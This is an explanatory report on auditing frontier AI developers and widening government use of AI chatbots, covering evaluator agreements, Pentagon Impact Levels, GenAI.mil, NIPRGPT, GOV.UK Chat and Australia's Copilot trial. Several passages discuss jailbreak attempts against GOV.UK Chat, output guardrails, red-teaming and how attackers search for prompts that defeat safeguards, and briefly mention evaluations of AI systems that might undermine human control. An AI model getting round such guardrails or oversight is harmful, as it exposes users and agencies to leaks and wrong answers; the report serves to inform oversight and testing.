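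Stan summarizes the companies' replies to Reuters. Anthropic said its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but new ones need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It normally cuts confidential details, but evaluators may tell readers if the cuts were substantial. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR and said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

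METR's own reviews show how much the terms can vary within a year:

- In the pilot that began in February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could not veto the public report. They could redact non-public information about themselves, and any participant could leave without METR telling anyone.
- For the misalignment review published on 20 October, which Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to before the new arrangement, Anthropic could veto the whole thing or redact any part. It did neither, though METR made minor changes after the company's comments.
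- For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

The November terms are the most useful to a buyer because they at least let the buyer tell when a conclusion rests on hidden evidence. The right to leave silently is the most damaging term, since a company with alarming results could have dropped out of the pilot and a reader would see only the four companies that stayed.

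### Who should write the test?

Even an auditor with full access and freedom to publish needs something to audit against. Cotra (2026), who works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. This is a serious objection to certifying a developer as safe, but it is less of a problem for a benefits office, which can define exactly what counts as a wrong appeal deadline.

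The developers may write some of the criteria themselves. *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, from The Information, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves. The companies know the technology best, but they would also have an interest in writing a test they could pass. In the brokers' case, a government regulator has to approve the rules.

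Executive Order 14409 has the opposite problem, since it keeps the companies out of the decision and leaves it to one agency. The NSA's director both sets the classified standard and applies it, so the Federation of American Scientists worries about errors that nobody outside would catch. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and a threshold of 80, but ten of the tasks are broken and can't be completed. A model that completes 78 of the 90 working tasks, or 87 per cent, would escape the label. An outside team that tried the tasks might well find the broken ones. More than two dozen groups from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework around the benchmark (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

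The Federation wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are organizations that universities or nonprofits run for the government under long-term agreements. The Federation suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cyber security. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do after a FedRAMP assessment.

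The Federation of American Scientists concedes that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already hold Pentagon contracts. The work would still cost money. If each assessment cost as much as an AAL-1 audit, assessing 20 models a year would cost $6 million to $12 million, about as much as CAISSI's annual budget. Delay could also be a problem, since a ten-day outside assessment could use up a third of the government's 30-day window.

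The centres would reduce both problems by checking the benchmark in advance and later re-examining a sample of the NSA's decisions, instead of assessing every model. They would find most broken tasks without delaying a release.

The centres' dependence on the Pentagon is harder to fix. The NSA is part of the Pentagon and sponsors one of the four suggested centres, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre that publicly embarrassed the NSA would be criticizing its own customer, as Faculty would be if it criticized Anthropic. The centres would therefore be better at catching honest technical mistakes than at resisting pressure from above. A national laboratory that answers to the Energy Department would be a safer choice, particularly if it sent its classified findings to Congress.

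### The FRONTIER Act

A developer is free to change the terms of a voluntary agreement or end it. A House bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (H.R. 9925), could change that. Goyal and colleagues cite it as an example of federal legislation that would require audits of frontier AI companies. The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026, and Rubio-Licht counts OpenAI among its backers. It was still a proposal in late November and will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will probably have to introduce it again.

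Requiring audits by law would not by itself make auditors independent, because a company could still choose its auditor, pay it and edit its report. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

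How such a law defines an incident matters just as much. California already requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines them narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger the duty to report.

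## Why do deployments often begin on unclassified networks?

Even a thorough audit leaves some doubt about how a model will behave in daily use, so an agency can limit any damage by starting where the information is least sensitive. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI site for its whole workforce, opened in December 2025 for unclassified work only. But by then Anthropic's Claude had been available on a Secret-level system for about a year, so caution can't fully explain where the Pentagon's deployments began.

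### The Impact Levels

The Pentagon's Impact Levels grade cloud services by the information they may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, wrote the rules for providers in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). The numbering skips 1 and 3 because DISA merged those levels into adjacent ones, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* explains.

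| Level | Information allowed | Separation from other customers | Usual connection for military users | Provider's staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and unclassified information below CUI | As FedRAMP requires | The internet | Any nationality, with a basic background check |
| 4 | CUI and some data on military missions | Strong separation by software | Approved gateways from NIPRNet, the unclassified military network | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents, with a deeper check |
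| 5 | CUI that needs more protection, and data from unclassified national security systems | Separate hardware from customers outside the federal government | As for Level 4 | As for Level 4, with a still deeper check for staff who can see customers' data |
| 6 | Information up to Secret | A closed, dedicated system in a building approved for classified work | SIPRNet, the Secret military network | US citizens with at least a Secret clearance |

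DISA's guide isn't quite consistent about Level 5. One passage allows separation by software at all unclassified levels, but the rule for Level 5 requires separate hardware. DISA has marked that rule as under review.

Level 7 is missing from the table because the guide covers nothing above Secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". The German broadcaster DW instead described Levels 6 and 7 together as networks for information up to Secret, which would leave Level 7 with no separate purpose. Level 7 most likely means Top Secret and other information above Secret. Other Pentagon rules apply to those systems, so a buyer can't look up what the provider of a product "approved for IL7" had to do, as they could for Level 6.

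As with FedRAMP, a commercial service generally needs two approvals. DISA first issues a provisional authorization for a particular level, using the provider's FedRAMP evidence where it can. The organization that wants the service then completes its own authorization to operate (ATO). The guide doesn't require a provider to start at a low level. Assessors check the service against the highest level the provider expects to need, and approval at that level automatically covers the lower ones. A provider with a military sponsor, cleared staff and a suitable building could therefore go straight to Level 6.

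### Safety reasons for starting low

Leaking Secret information can do far more damage than leaking a draft catering contract, but the total harm also depends on how many people use a system and how easily an attacker can reach it. GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026. If one in 10,000 pasted in something forbidden each month, the Pentagon would have 170 incidents a month. A classified pilot with 5,000 users and the same rate would have one every two months. Starting on unclassified networks therefore makes the worst leaks less likely but may well produce more leaks overall. This is usually a good trade because few leaks from an unclassified office system could lead to deaths, such as the killing of an informant.

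Mistakes in unclassified work also tend to be easier to correct. If a chatbot makes an error on a travel form, for example, someone can fill it in again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, quotes a person familiar with OpenAI's military work as saying that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, much of it routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

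An unclassified network does not keep a model away from dangerous tasks, though. Even Level 4 can hold data that directly supports military operations. When the Pentagon launched a military version of ChatGPT, it said that staff could use it for planning, without specifying whether that included planning operations. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that an official, asked about targeting, intelligence analysis and decisions to use force, replied that the site's tools could handle CUI at Level 5 but did not say whether staff could use them for those tasks.

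A large group of users can also reveal rare faults. By May 2026, GenAI.mil's users had sent tens of millions of prompts, according to the Pentagon's release *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities*. A fault that appears once in 100,000 prompts would turn up about 100 times in 10 million. In a classified trial where 200 people each sent ten prompts a day, it would turn up about once every 50 working days. This is a good safety reason to start with unclassified work, but only if users notice the faults and someone collects their reports. In that release, the Pentagon gave counts of users, prompts and agents (AI programs that carry out tasks) but no error rate.

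Staff may also turn to unapproved tools if they have no approved one. NOTUS reports that in June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency warned that such "shadow AI" could leak data. It is safer for a clerk to use a Level 5 service, even one that sometimes makes things up, than to paste a contract into a personal chatbot account. This is a reason to offer an unclassified tool early and to many people at once, whereas most other safety arguments support starting with a small group.

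### Reasons of convenience

A provider can save months by using a cloud that already has approval, but this doesn't explain why the biggest companies would start on unclassified networks, because approved classified clouds were available to them too. In May 2025, Leigh Palmer (2025), a vice president at Google's public sector business, announced that Google's cloud for isolated networks had gained Level 6 approval, in addition to its existing approvals for Level 5 and Top Secret. Seven months later, GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini at Level 5. AWS also has accredited clouds for Secret and Top Secret work. DISA requires a software service to earn its own approval even when it runs on an approved cloud, but this requirement applies at Level 5 as well.

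Staffing is a better explanation. A company working at Level 6 can give access only to US citizens with clearances, and at least five of its people need the most thorough background investigation. Users on a Secret network need clearances too. At Level 5 the company can also employ permanent residents, and it has many more potential users. Starting there mostly saves time and money, but the clearance rules can also affect safety if the engineers who best understand a model's odd behaviour aren't cleared to read the conversations in which it occurs. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promised cleared engineers and cleared safety researchers for its classified work.

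Classified systems also need separate approval. Before DISA approves a commercial service at Level 6, the company must have clearances for its facilities and managers, or show that it can get them. If the servers are off military property, the Pentagon's industrial security officials are also involved. These requirements may make classified approval take longer, but they aren't a reason to delay starting it, because an agency can pursue classified and unclassified approval at the same time.

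Unclassified systems are easier to update, so staff can get better models and providers can repair dangerous faults sooner. A Level 6 system has to be closed off, including the part that engineers use to manage it, so a provider can't simply send a new version from its ordinary offices. Updates to unclassified systems can still be slow. When ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, staff got GPT-5.4 Terra, with GPT-5.6 Terra to follow "soon", according to a source in DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 more than seven weeks earlier.

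### What can go wrong on an unclassified network

Much unclassified information is still too sensitive to publish. The Air Force's chatbot, NIPRGPT, was approved for CUI at Level 5. Even so, the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) told users not to enter personal information, protected health records, export-controlled technical data or anything classified. The ban was sensible, but it relied heavily on users to recognize and leave out forbidden data. It also ruled out some of the most obvious office uses, such as summarizing a personnel complaint, which is hard to do without identifying the person who made it.

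The Air Force also warned users about "classification by compilation", where individually harmless items reveal something sensitive when combined. Suppose a logistics officer asks a chatbot to tidy up a fuel order, a list of cancelled leave, a booking for cold-weather kit and a maintenance schedule. None of the files is classified, but together they might show which squadron is about to leave, when, and roughly where it is going. A summary of them might therefore be classified. In an ordinary office, the files might be kept separately by four people. ChatGPT's military version can keep the files and conversations from a months-long project in one place, which is convenient for the officer but also makes it easier for anyone who breaks into the account to put the information together.

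The officer would then have what DISA calls a data spill, in which classified information or CUI reaches a system not approved to hold it. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cyber security at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* that once information is in, "it's not like you can back away and wipe it clean".

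DISA's rules make the problem more manageable by requiring providers to give the Pentagon a plan for removing spilled data. The preferred method is to delete the key that decrypts the data, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups. This works for a stored conversation, but not for copies already downloaded or for a model that has trained on the text. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, ChatGPT's military version keeps data inside its own environment and doesn't use it for training, so Touhill's warning applies less to that product than to a personal account.

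### NIPRGPT

The Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after NIPRNet, in June 2024. Its launch statement, *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*, presented the chatbot as a way for personnel to build skills while the government worked on other tools. NIPRGPT attracted 80,000 users in three months.

In April 2025 the Army, which had its own chatbot, CamoGPT, blocked NIPRGPT from its networks over cybersecurity and data concerns. Gabriel Chiulli, the Army technology official who made the decision, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Army was moving from experiments to real use with real data and wanted "guardrails in place" first. Weeks later the Army introduced a replacement that runs language models on secure local machines.

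The Air Force took a different view of the same chatbot. In July 2025 guidance, it said that NIPRGPT had an ATO and was fit for operational purposes, and that a certified Pentagon red team had extensively tested the infrastructure and the models. The guidance doesn't include the red team's findings and treats details of the system's security as CUI, so an outsider can't tell which service was right. Both could have been acting reasonably, because under DISA's rules for cloud services, an ATO from one part of the Pentagon doesn't cover the others, and the Army was free to accept less risk.

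NIPRGPT had reached 700,000 users when it closed on 31 December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, an Air Force spokesperson called it a "pathfinder" that had been instrumental in collecting data on real use. If so, the experiment at least informed the next unclassified system. However, DefenseScoop reported that users would lose their chat histories, that their files would not transfer automatically and that the Air Force had not provided an export tool.

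### GenAI.mil and its launch dates

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with a military version of Gemini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the whole workforce that he expected everyone to "log in, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". A pop-up announcing the site was so unexpected that at least one senior Army official and their office wondered whether hackers had sent it. The Pentagon had limited the data to Level 5 but did not try to limit the first group of users.

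The site passed one million users in two months, 1.3 million in five and 1.7 million by 31 August 2026, out of a workforce of just over three million. Growth slowed from about 500,000 new users a month in the first two months to about 100,000 a month afterwards. The totals count everyone who has ever used the site, so they don't measure current use.

Published accounts disagree about when ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil. The Pentagon signed an agreement with xAI for Grok on 22 December 2025, and the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* gave early 2026 as the target for deployment. On 9 February 2026, the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced a partnership to add ChatGPT, and OpenAI published *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* the same day.

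Several outlets then wrote as if the models were already available. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, listed xAI's product as on the site in early 2026, and Air & Space Forces Magazine described ChatGPT as a recent addition. On 23 February, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) described Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT as available in the military's unclassified systems.

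Later official accounts contradict this, at least for GenAI.mil. On 31 August the Department of War announced that it had "today launched" Grok for Government at Level 5, and ChatGPT Mil went live the same day. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez), published by the Pentagon's news service, says that the site started with Gemini and that the other two were now available too. MeriTalk also gave 31 August as the launch date.

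Most of the earlier reports probably confused an agreement with a launch. Axios may have been right in a narrower sense, because "unclassified systems" could include pilots outside GenAI.mil, and OpenAI had mentioned one with the Pentagon's AI office. Some staff may also have had early access. But Grok reached the workforce as a whole more than eight months after its agreement, and ChatGPT nearly seven months after its own. An agency that relies on press releases to learn which models its peers have tried could easily overestimate their experience by half a year.

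### Models that reached classified networks first

In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for the military, announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software. Claude ran on Amazon's cloud, in a Palantir environment with Level 6 accreditation. Scientific American wrote that this made Claude, by public accounts, the first large language model to operate inside classified systems. Palantir already had the secure environment and the military customers, so starting on a classified network was the convenient choice.

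The other main suppliers didn't follow a consistent order either:

| Model | Announced step towards classified use | General launch on GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Available at Level 6 in November 2024 | Not included by August 2026 |
| Gemini | Agreement by May 2026 | December 2025 |
| Grok | Agreement in February 2026 | August 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Agreement in February 2026 | August 2026 |

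Gemini was the only model available to ordinary staff before its maker was named in an announcement about classified use. Claude was never added to GenAI.mil because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on military use. Grok, which government reviewers had warned about, had an agreement for classified use six months before most staff could use it for paperwork. Court filings in June 2026 showed that the military had also used a government version of Grok in its Maven system during operations against Iran.

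On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection. It added Oracle hours later. The agreements cover Levels 6 and 7, and the Pentagon expected the systems to help combine data, understand events and support decisions in combat.

Breaking Defense described the companies' AI as approved for those networks, but the Pentagon's release said only that the companies had agreed to deploy it. Some were still finalizing their contracts, and the Pentagon gave no dates for when staff could use the models. A signed agreement doesn't grant an ATO, so the announcement doesn't show that any model had passed a security assessment at Level 6, or that its answers had been tested.

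### Was success on unclassified networks ever a condition?

Nothing in the public record indicates that the Pentagon required a model to do well in unclassified use before accepting it for classified use. DISA's guide requires no trial period at a lower level. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all reached classified use, or agreements for it, before any general launch on GenAI.mil, so the Pentagon couldn't have based its decisions to accept them on how they performed there. It could still have set a condition privately or relied on unclassified pilots elsewhere.

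The reasons officials gave in public were mainly about supply. In February, Axios reported that the Pentagon had sped up its classified talks with Google and OpenAI because it might soon lose Claude. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". That is a sound reason to have several suppliers, but it isn't evidence that each supplier's model is good enough for the work.

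OpenAI said it had held back from classified work because it didn't think its safeguards were ready. It said it later agreed to a deployment in which it would run the safety filters itself and keep cleared staff involved. This was a safety reason for waiting, but it concerned the company's own controls, and OpenAI didn't cite any results from unclassified military use.

Even the evidence in the 2024 announcement about Claude came from outside government. Palantir's technology chief cited an American insurer that had used Claude and Palantir's software to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. He gave no error rate, and results in insurance underwriting are a poor guide to performance in intelligence analysis.

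Gemini is the only model for which GenAI.mil could have served as a proper trial, because staff had used it there for almost five months before the May agreements. The Pentagon cited GenAI.mil when it announced those agreements, saying that staff had cut many tasks "from months to days". An official deciding whether Gemini should summarize Secret reports would also need to know how often its summaries of unclassified reports had left out something important.

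## How is use widened step by step?

GenAI.mil opened to the Pentagon's whole workforce at once and had 1.7 million users in under nine months. Britain and Australia expanded use more slowly and published more about what they found. Britain tested a public chatbot with a dozen people in 2023 and expanded it into an app with more than half a million users in 2026. Australia gave an office assistant to several thousand staff for six months and surveyed them before, during and after.

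### Four ways for use to grow

An agency can give a model more users, more sensitive data, more serious decisions or more freedom to act without a person's approval.

Adding users leads to more mistakes, even if the error rate stays the same. It also brings new kinds of request, because the first volunteers tend to be keen on AI and later users may not be. Leaks are more harmful when the system handles more sensitive data, as are wrong answers when it is used for more serious decisions.

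An agency can give an AI system more freedom to act in small steps. At first, a benefits office's chatbot only drafts text, and a caseworker decides whether to use it. Later it might prepare a change to a claimant's bank details and wait for a caseworker to click "approve". Later still, it might make the change itself and list it for review that evening, by which time a payment may already have gone to the wrong account. Requiring approval protects claimants less than it seems to, because a caseworker who gets 300 requests a day may stop reading them.

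These increases multiply. On the office's earlier figures, caseworkers catch 180 of the 200 mistakes in 10,000 letters a month, so about 20 get through. If the office extends the chatbot to other regions and sends 30,000 letters a month, about 60 mistakes will get through. If it keeps to 10,000 but lets the chatbot send them unchecked, all 200 will. Doing both with the same model lets 600 through.

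Widening use in one way at a time is safer. If an office expanded to new regions and reduced caseworker review at the same time, and complaints then rose, it couldn't easily tell whether claims in the new regions were harder or caseworkers had been catching more errors than anyone realized.

### What makes a gate real

A gate is the decision point between two stages of a rollout. It needs a criterion set in advance, a measurement of whether the criterion is met, a named decision-maker, and a way to return to the previous stage. Without these, a rollout tends to continue by default because people already use the system and like it.

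Suppose the office wants to expand the chatbot's use from 20 caseworkers to 200. Before the trial starts, it commits in writing to expand only if at most five of 1,000 letters sent to claimants contain a mistake. Based on its earlier figures, it expects about two letters with mistakes. A chatbot with that error rate would pass about 98 per cent of the time, while one with five times that rate would pass about 7 per cent of the time.

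To measure this, staff from outside the trial have to compare all 1,000 letters with the case files. Counting complaints would take less work but would miss most errors, since a claimant whose letter gives the wrong deadline has no reason to doubt it.

One person who answers for the letters, such as the head of claims, should decide whether to widen use, rather than a committee that only "notes progress". That person should also be able to hold use at its current level. If seven letters were wrong and all concerned self-employed claimants, it might be sensible to stay at 20 caseworkers and take those claims out of the trial.

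To be able to withdraw the chatbot, the office has to keep its old templates and enough people who can write letters without help. An office that has already cut its letter-writing team can't really withdraw. The office also needs a record of which letters the chatbot drafted so that it can correct them. Setting an end date for the pilot helps too, because the pilot then stops unless someone decides to renew it.

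### How much can a clean pilot prove?

The 3/*n* limit for *n* random tests without a failure is approximately the failure rate at which such a run would have a 5 per cent chance. If each test fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

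A thousand tests without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, though the real rate might be zero. If 1.7 million people each sent one prompt a day, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 5,100 failures a day.

A pilot of 20,000 prompts with no observed failures lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.015 per cent, or 255 failures a day, provided that someone notices every failure. If users notice only one failure in ten, that limit applies only to noticed failures, and the limit on all failures is ten times higher.

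| Prompts with no reported failure | Share of failures noticed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures still possible at 1.7 million prompts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | 0.3% | 5,100 |
| 20,000 | One in ten | 0.15% | 2,550 |
| 20,000 | All | 0.015% | 255 |
| 510,000 | All | 0.0006% | 10 |

An agency that paid reviewers to check 2,000 answers properly would get the same limit, 0.15 per cent, as one that collected 20,000 answers and waited for complaints. Checking a small pilot carefully can therefore be more useful than running a large one without such checks.

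Requiring a pilot to finish without any failures is also a strict criterion. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000, a pilot of 20,000 prompts would have only about a 14 per cent chance of meeting it. That may be right for a chatbot that could disclose someone's medical file, but it would be absurd for spelling mistakes.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and equally likely to fail. An agency learns much less from 20,000 prompts by 50 people who mostly summarize meetings than from the same number by 5,000 people in different jobs. The calculation also assumes that later use will resemble the pilot, with the same model and settings and similar requests.

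Attackers deliberately break these assumptions by searching for a prompt that works, then repeating it and perhaps sharing it. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, a pilot of 20,000 ordinary prompts has a 98 per cent chance of missing it, but anyone who finds it could succeed every time. The 3/*n* limit applies only to accidents, so an agency still needs red-teaming to look for attacks.

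### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, built its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. The chatbot searches published guidance for passages relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer with links to the sources. It draws only on public guidance and makes no decisions, so until recently its use widened mainly to more people and more topics.

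The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran its first generative AI experiment in five phases of a couple of weeks each, according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Three phases were internal and included red-teaming by colleagues from across government. A dozen users then tried the chatbot, and when that went well GDS invited 1,000 more. In a survey with 157 responses, nearly 70 per cent found the answers useful and just under 65 per cent were satisfied.

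Experts who checked a sample of the answers found that accuracy fell short of what GOV.UK requires and that the chatbot made things up in a few cases. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. GDS went back to work on the chatbot for most of a year, although it would probably have passed if popularity had been the only criterion.

Red-teaming changed the design in the meantime. The Government Digital Service's technical note *Output guardrails* (July 2024) records that testers had exposed problems the team didn't believe it could solve by rewording the model's instructions. The team decided to check each finished answer before the user saw it.

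The next pilot, in November 2024, was for people running businesses. *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes the Government Digital Service's plan to link to the chatbot from selected business pages and admit users from a waiting list, for an estimated four weeks. Specialists from the tax authority helped score the chatbot's answers. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports a limit of 15,000 users and links from 30 pages.

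A pilot inside the GOV.UK app followed in 2025. DSIT, GDS's parent department, published the public record of it, *GOV.UK Chat*, which describes something close to a proper gate. It lists the Director of Products and Services as the senior owner and limits the test to 2,000 users, who would lose access after four weeks. GDS completed a data protection assessment and a security check that September. The security check and separate tests by the AI Security Institute both found the chatbot resilient overall, but both findings came with a warning that nobody could guarantee it would resist every attack.

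| Stage | People | Main limit | What GDS did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | A dozen, then 1,000 invited | Invitation only | Worked on accuracy and added guardrails |
| From November 2024 | 10,136 | Business pages, with a waiting list | Let the chatbot ask users to clarify vague questions |
| 2025 | 641 | Test version of the app, for four weeks | Opened the chatbot to all app users |
| 26 March to 14 May 2026 | More than 7,800 | No publicity | Announced the launch |

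### What the British pilots found

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent in the latest, as measured by experts and automated tools. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content. Inaccurate answers often dealt with only part of the question. The chatbot answered 88 per cent of the questions within its scope.

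It's hard to say what caused the improvement because GDS changed the search, the instructions, the guardrails and the model. It moved from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 2023 to GPT-4o in 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. The pilot with 10,136 people therefore tested a different model from the one app users first received in 2025.

User satisfaction seems to be a poor guide to accuracy. In the app pilot, 73 per cent of users found the chatbot useful and 64 per cent were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023. The app pilot figures appear to come from 45 survey responses, so true satisfaction could have been anywhere from about 50 to 77 per cent. Even so, GDS would have had little sign that the answers were improving if it had relied on satisfaction alone.

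The Government Digital Service (GDS) counted 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot during the two public pilots, about one for every 52 questions, and reported that its guardrails stopped them all. If the attempts had been random trials, the 3/*n* rule would put the success rate below about 0.6 per cent. They weren't random, since some people probably tried the same well-known tricks and a new trick might work every time. The result also depends on GDS having recognized any jailbreak that succeeded. *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), which GDS wrote before the first of these pilots, admitted that a successful jailbreak "remains a possibility".

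On 26 March 2026 the Government Digital Service (GDS) opened the chatbot to everyone with the app but didn't announce it. In the seven weeks before the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported the same level of performance as in the pilot. The unannounced period let GDS observe real use before the launch drew more people. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that month, all of whom could now opt in.

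If each of them asked one question a month within the chatbot's scope, and it answered 88 per cent of them with 90 per cent accuracy, it would give about 50,000 inaccurate answers a month. Many would be merely incomplete, but an incomplete answer can do harm if it leaves out a deadline. GDS hasn't published a breakdown of errors by potential harm. Because people often ask the chatbot about tax and benefits, that breakdown would be more useful than the overall score.

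The pilots clearly changed what the Government Digital Service (GDS) did, but it is harder to tell whether they could have stopped the launch. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria: whether answers stick to the guidance, address the question, get the facts right, include the necessary details, stay consistent and avoid inappropriate content. It gives no minimum score for any of them. An outsider can't know whether GDS would have launched with a score of 85 per cent, or who would have made that decision.

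GDS has mainly responded to misplaced trust by warning users. New users see three screens, one of which tells them that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources. GDS found that people appreciated the links under each answer, but this doesn't show that they clicked on them. Counting how many users open the source before acting would give better evidence that the warnings work.

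### The next steps for GOV.UK Chat

In August 2026, the Government Digital Service (GDS) still called the chatbot "experimental" in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). Its roadmap entry, *GOV.UK app*, describes one of several plans that would widen use in new ways, a first pilot of an AI assistant that helps people aged 16 to 24 explore careers and take the next step, such as applying for a job or training. An assistant that explains apprenticeships can misinform a user, and one that also fills in the application could send the wrong details to an employer. The 90 per cent accuracy figure does not measure how often that would happen.

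By March 2027 GDS also plans to show users the first part of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average in testing, and satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster ones. But the guardrail added in 2024 checks an answer before anyone sees it, and GDS acknowledges that it would have to redesign some guardrails. This change could weaken a safeguard even though it adds no users or new data, so GDS would be wise to repeat the jailbreak tests first.

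### Australia's Copilot trial

Australia's first government-wide trial of generative AI had a much simpler design. In November 2023 the government announced a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Teams and other office software. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) explains that Copilot was quick to deploy because staff already knew the office software and the government already had contracts with Microsoft.

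The trial ran for the first half of 2024. The evaluation counted 5,765 licences in 56 agencies, while GovTech Review's *DTA releases report into whole-of-government trial of GenAI* (2024) reported more than 7,600 staff in over 60 agencies. Some agencies ran their own evaluations and did not take part in the central one, which may explain part of the difference. The trial cost more than A$1.2 million, according to Information Age's *Govt flags challenges of Microsoft Copilot AI trial*.

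The agency set four objectives in advance, covering staff experience, productivity, adoption and unintended effects. It surveyed 1,556 people before they used Copilot, 1,159 during the trial and 831 afterwards, and added focus groups and interviews. These were the main results:

- 86 per cent wanted to keep Copilot, but only a third used it daily.
- 69 per cent agreed that it made their work faster, and 61 per cent that it made their work better.
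- Participants estimated that they saved up to an hour on tasks such as summarizing and writing first drafts, though up to 7 per cent said that Copilot added time to some activities.
- 61 per cent of managers could not confidently tell which work Copilot had produced.

These results show what volunteers thought of Copilot. Participants nominated themselves and estimated their own time savings, and the final survey covered only about one in seven licences. Agencies also started at different times and used different versions, because Microsoft kept releasing new ones. The evaluation found that checking and editing Copilot's output used up some of the time saved, but it gave no error rate, so an agency that wanted to know how often Copilot's summaries were wrong would have had to measure that itself.

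The managers' answers matter for any later step because a manager who can't tell which briefing Copilot wrote can't give it the extra scrutiny it may need. Staff would therefore have to label such work. The evaluation recommended clear rules on disclosure and accountability, and warned that Copilot could magnify the risks of poor data security. For example, a file that everyone in an agency can open may be safe while nobody knows it exists, but an assistant that searches everything can find it.

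The trial was a weak gate. It had objectives and measurements, but the evaluation did not specify what results would lead the government to extend Copilot or drop it. It ended with eight recommendations and left the choice of product to each agency. iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search* reported that the veterans' department, which had not taken part at first, started its own small Copilot trial more than a year later.

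### What followed in Australia

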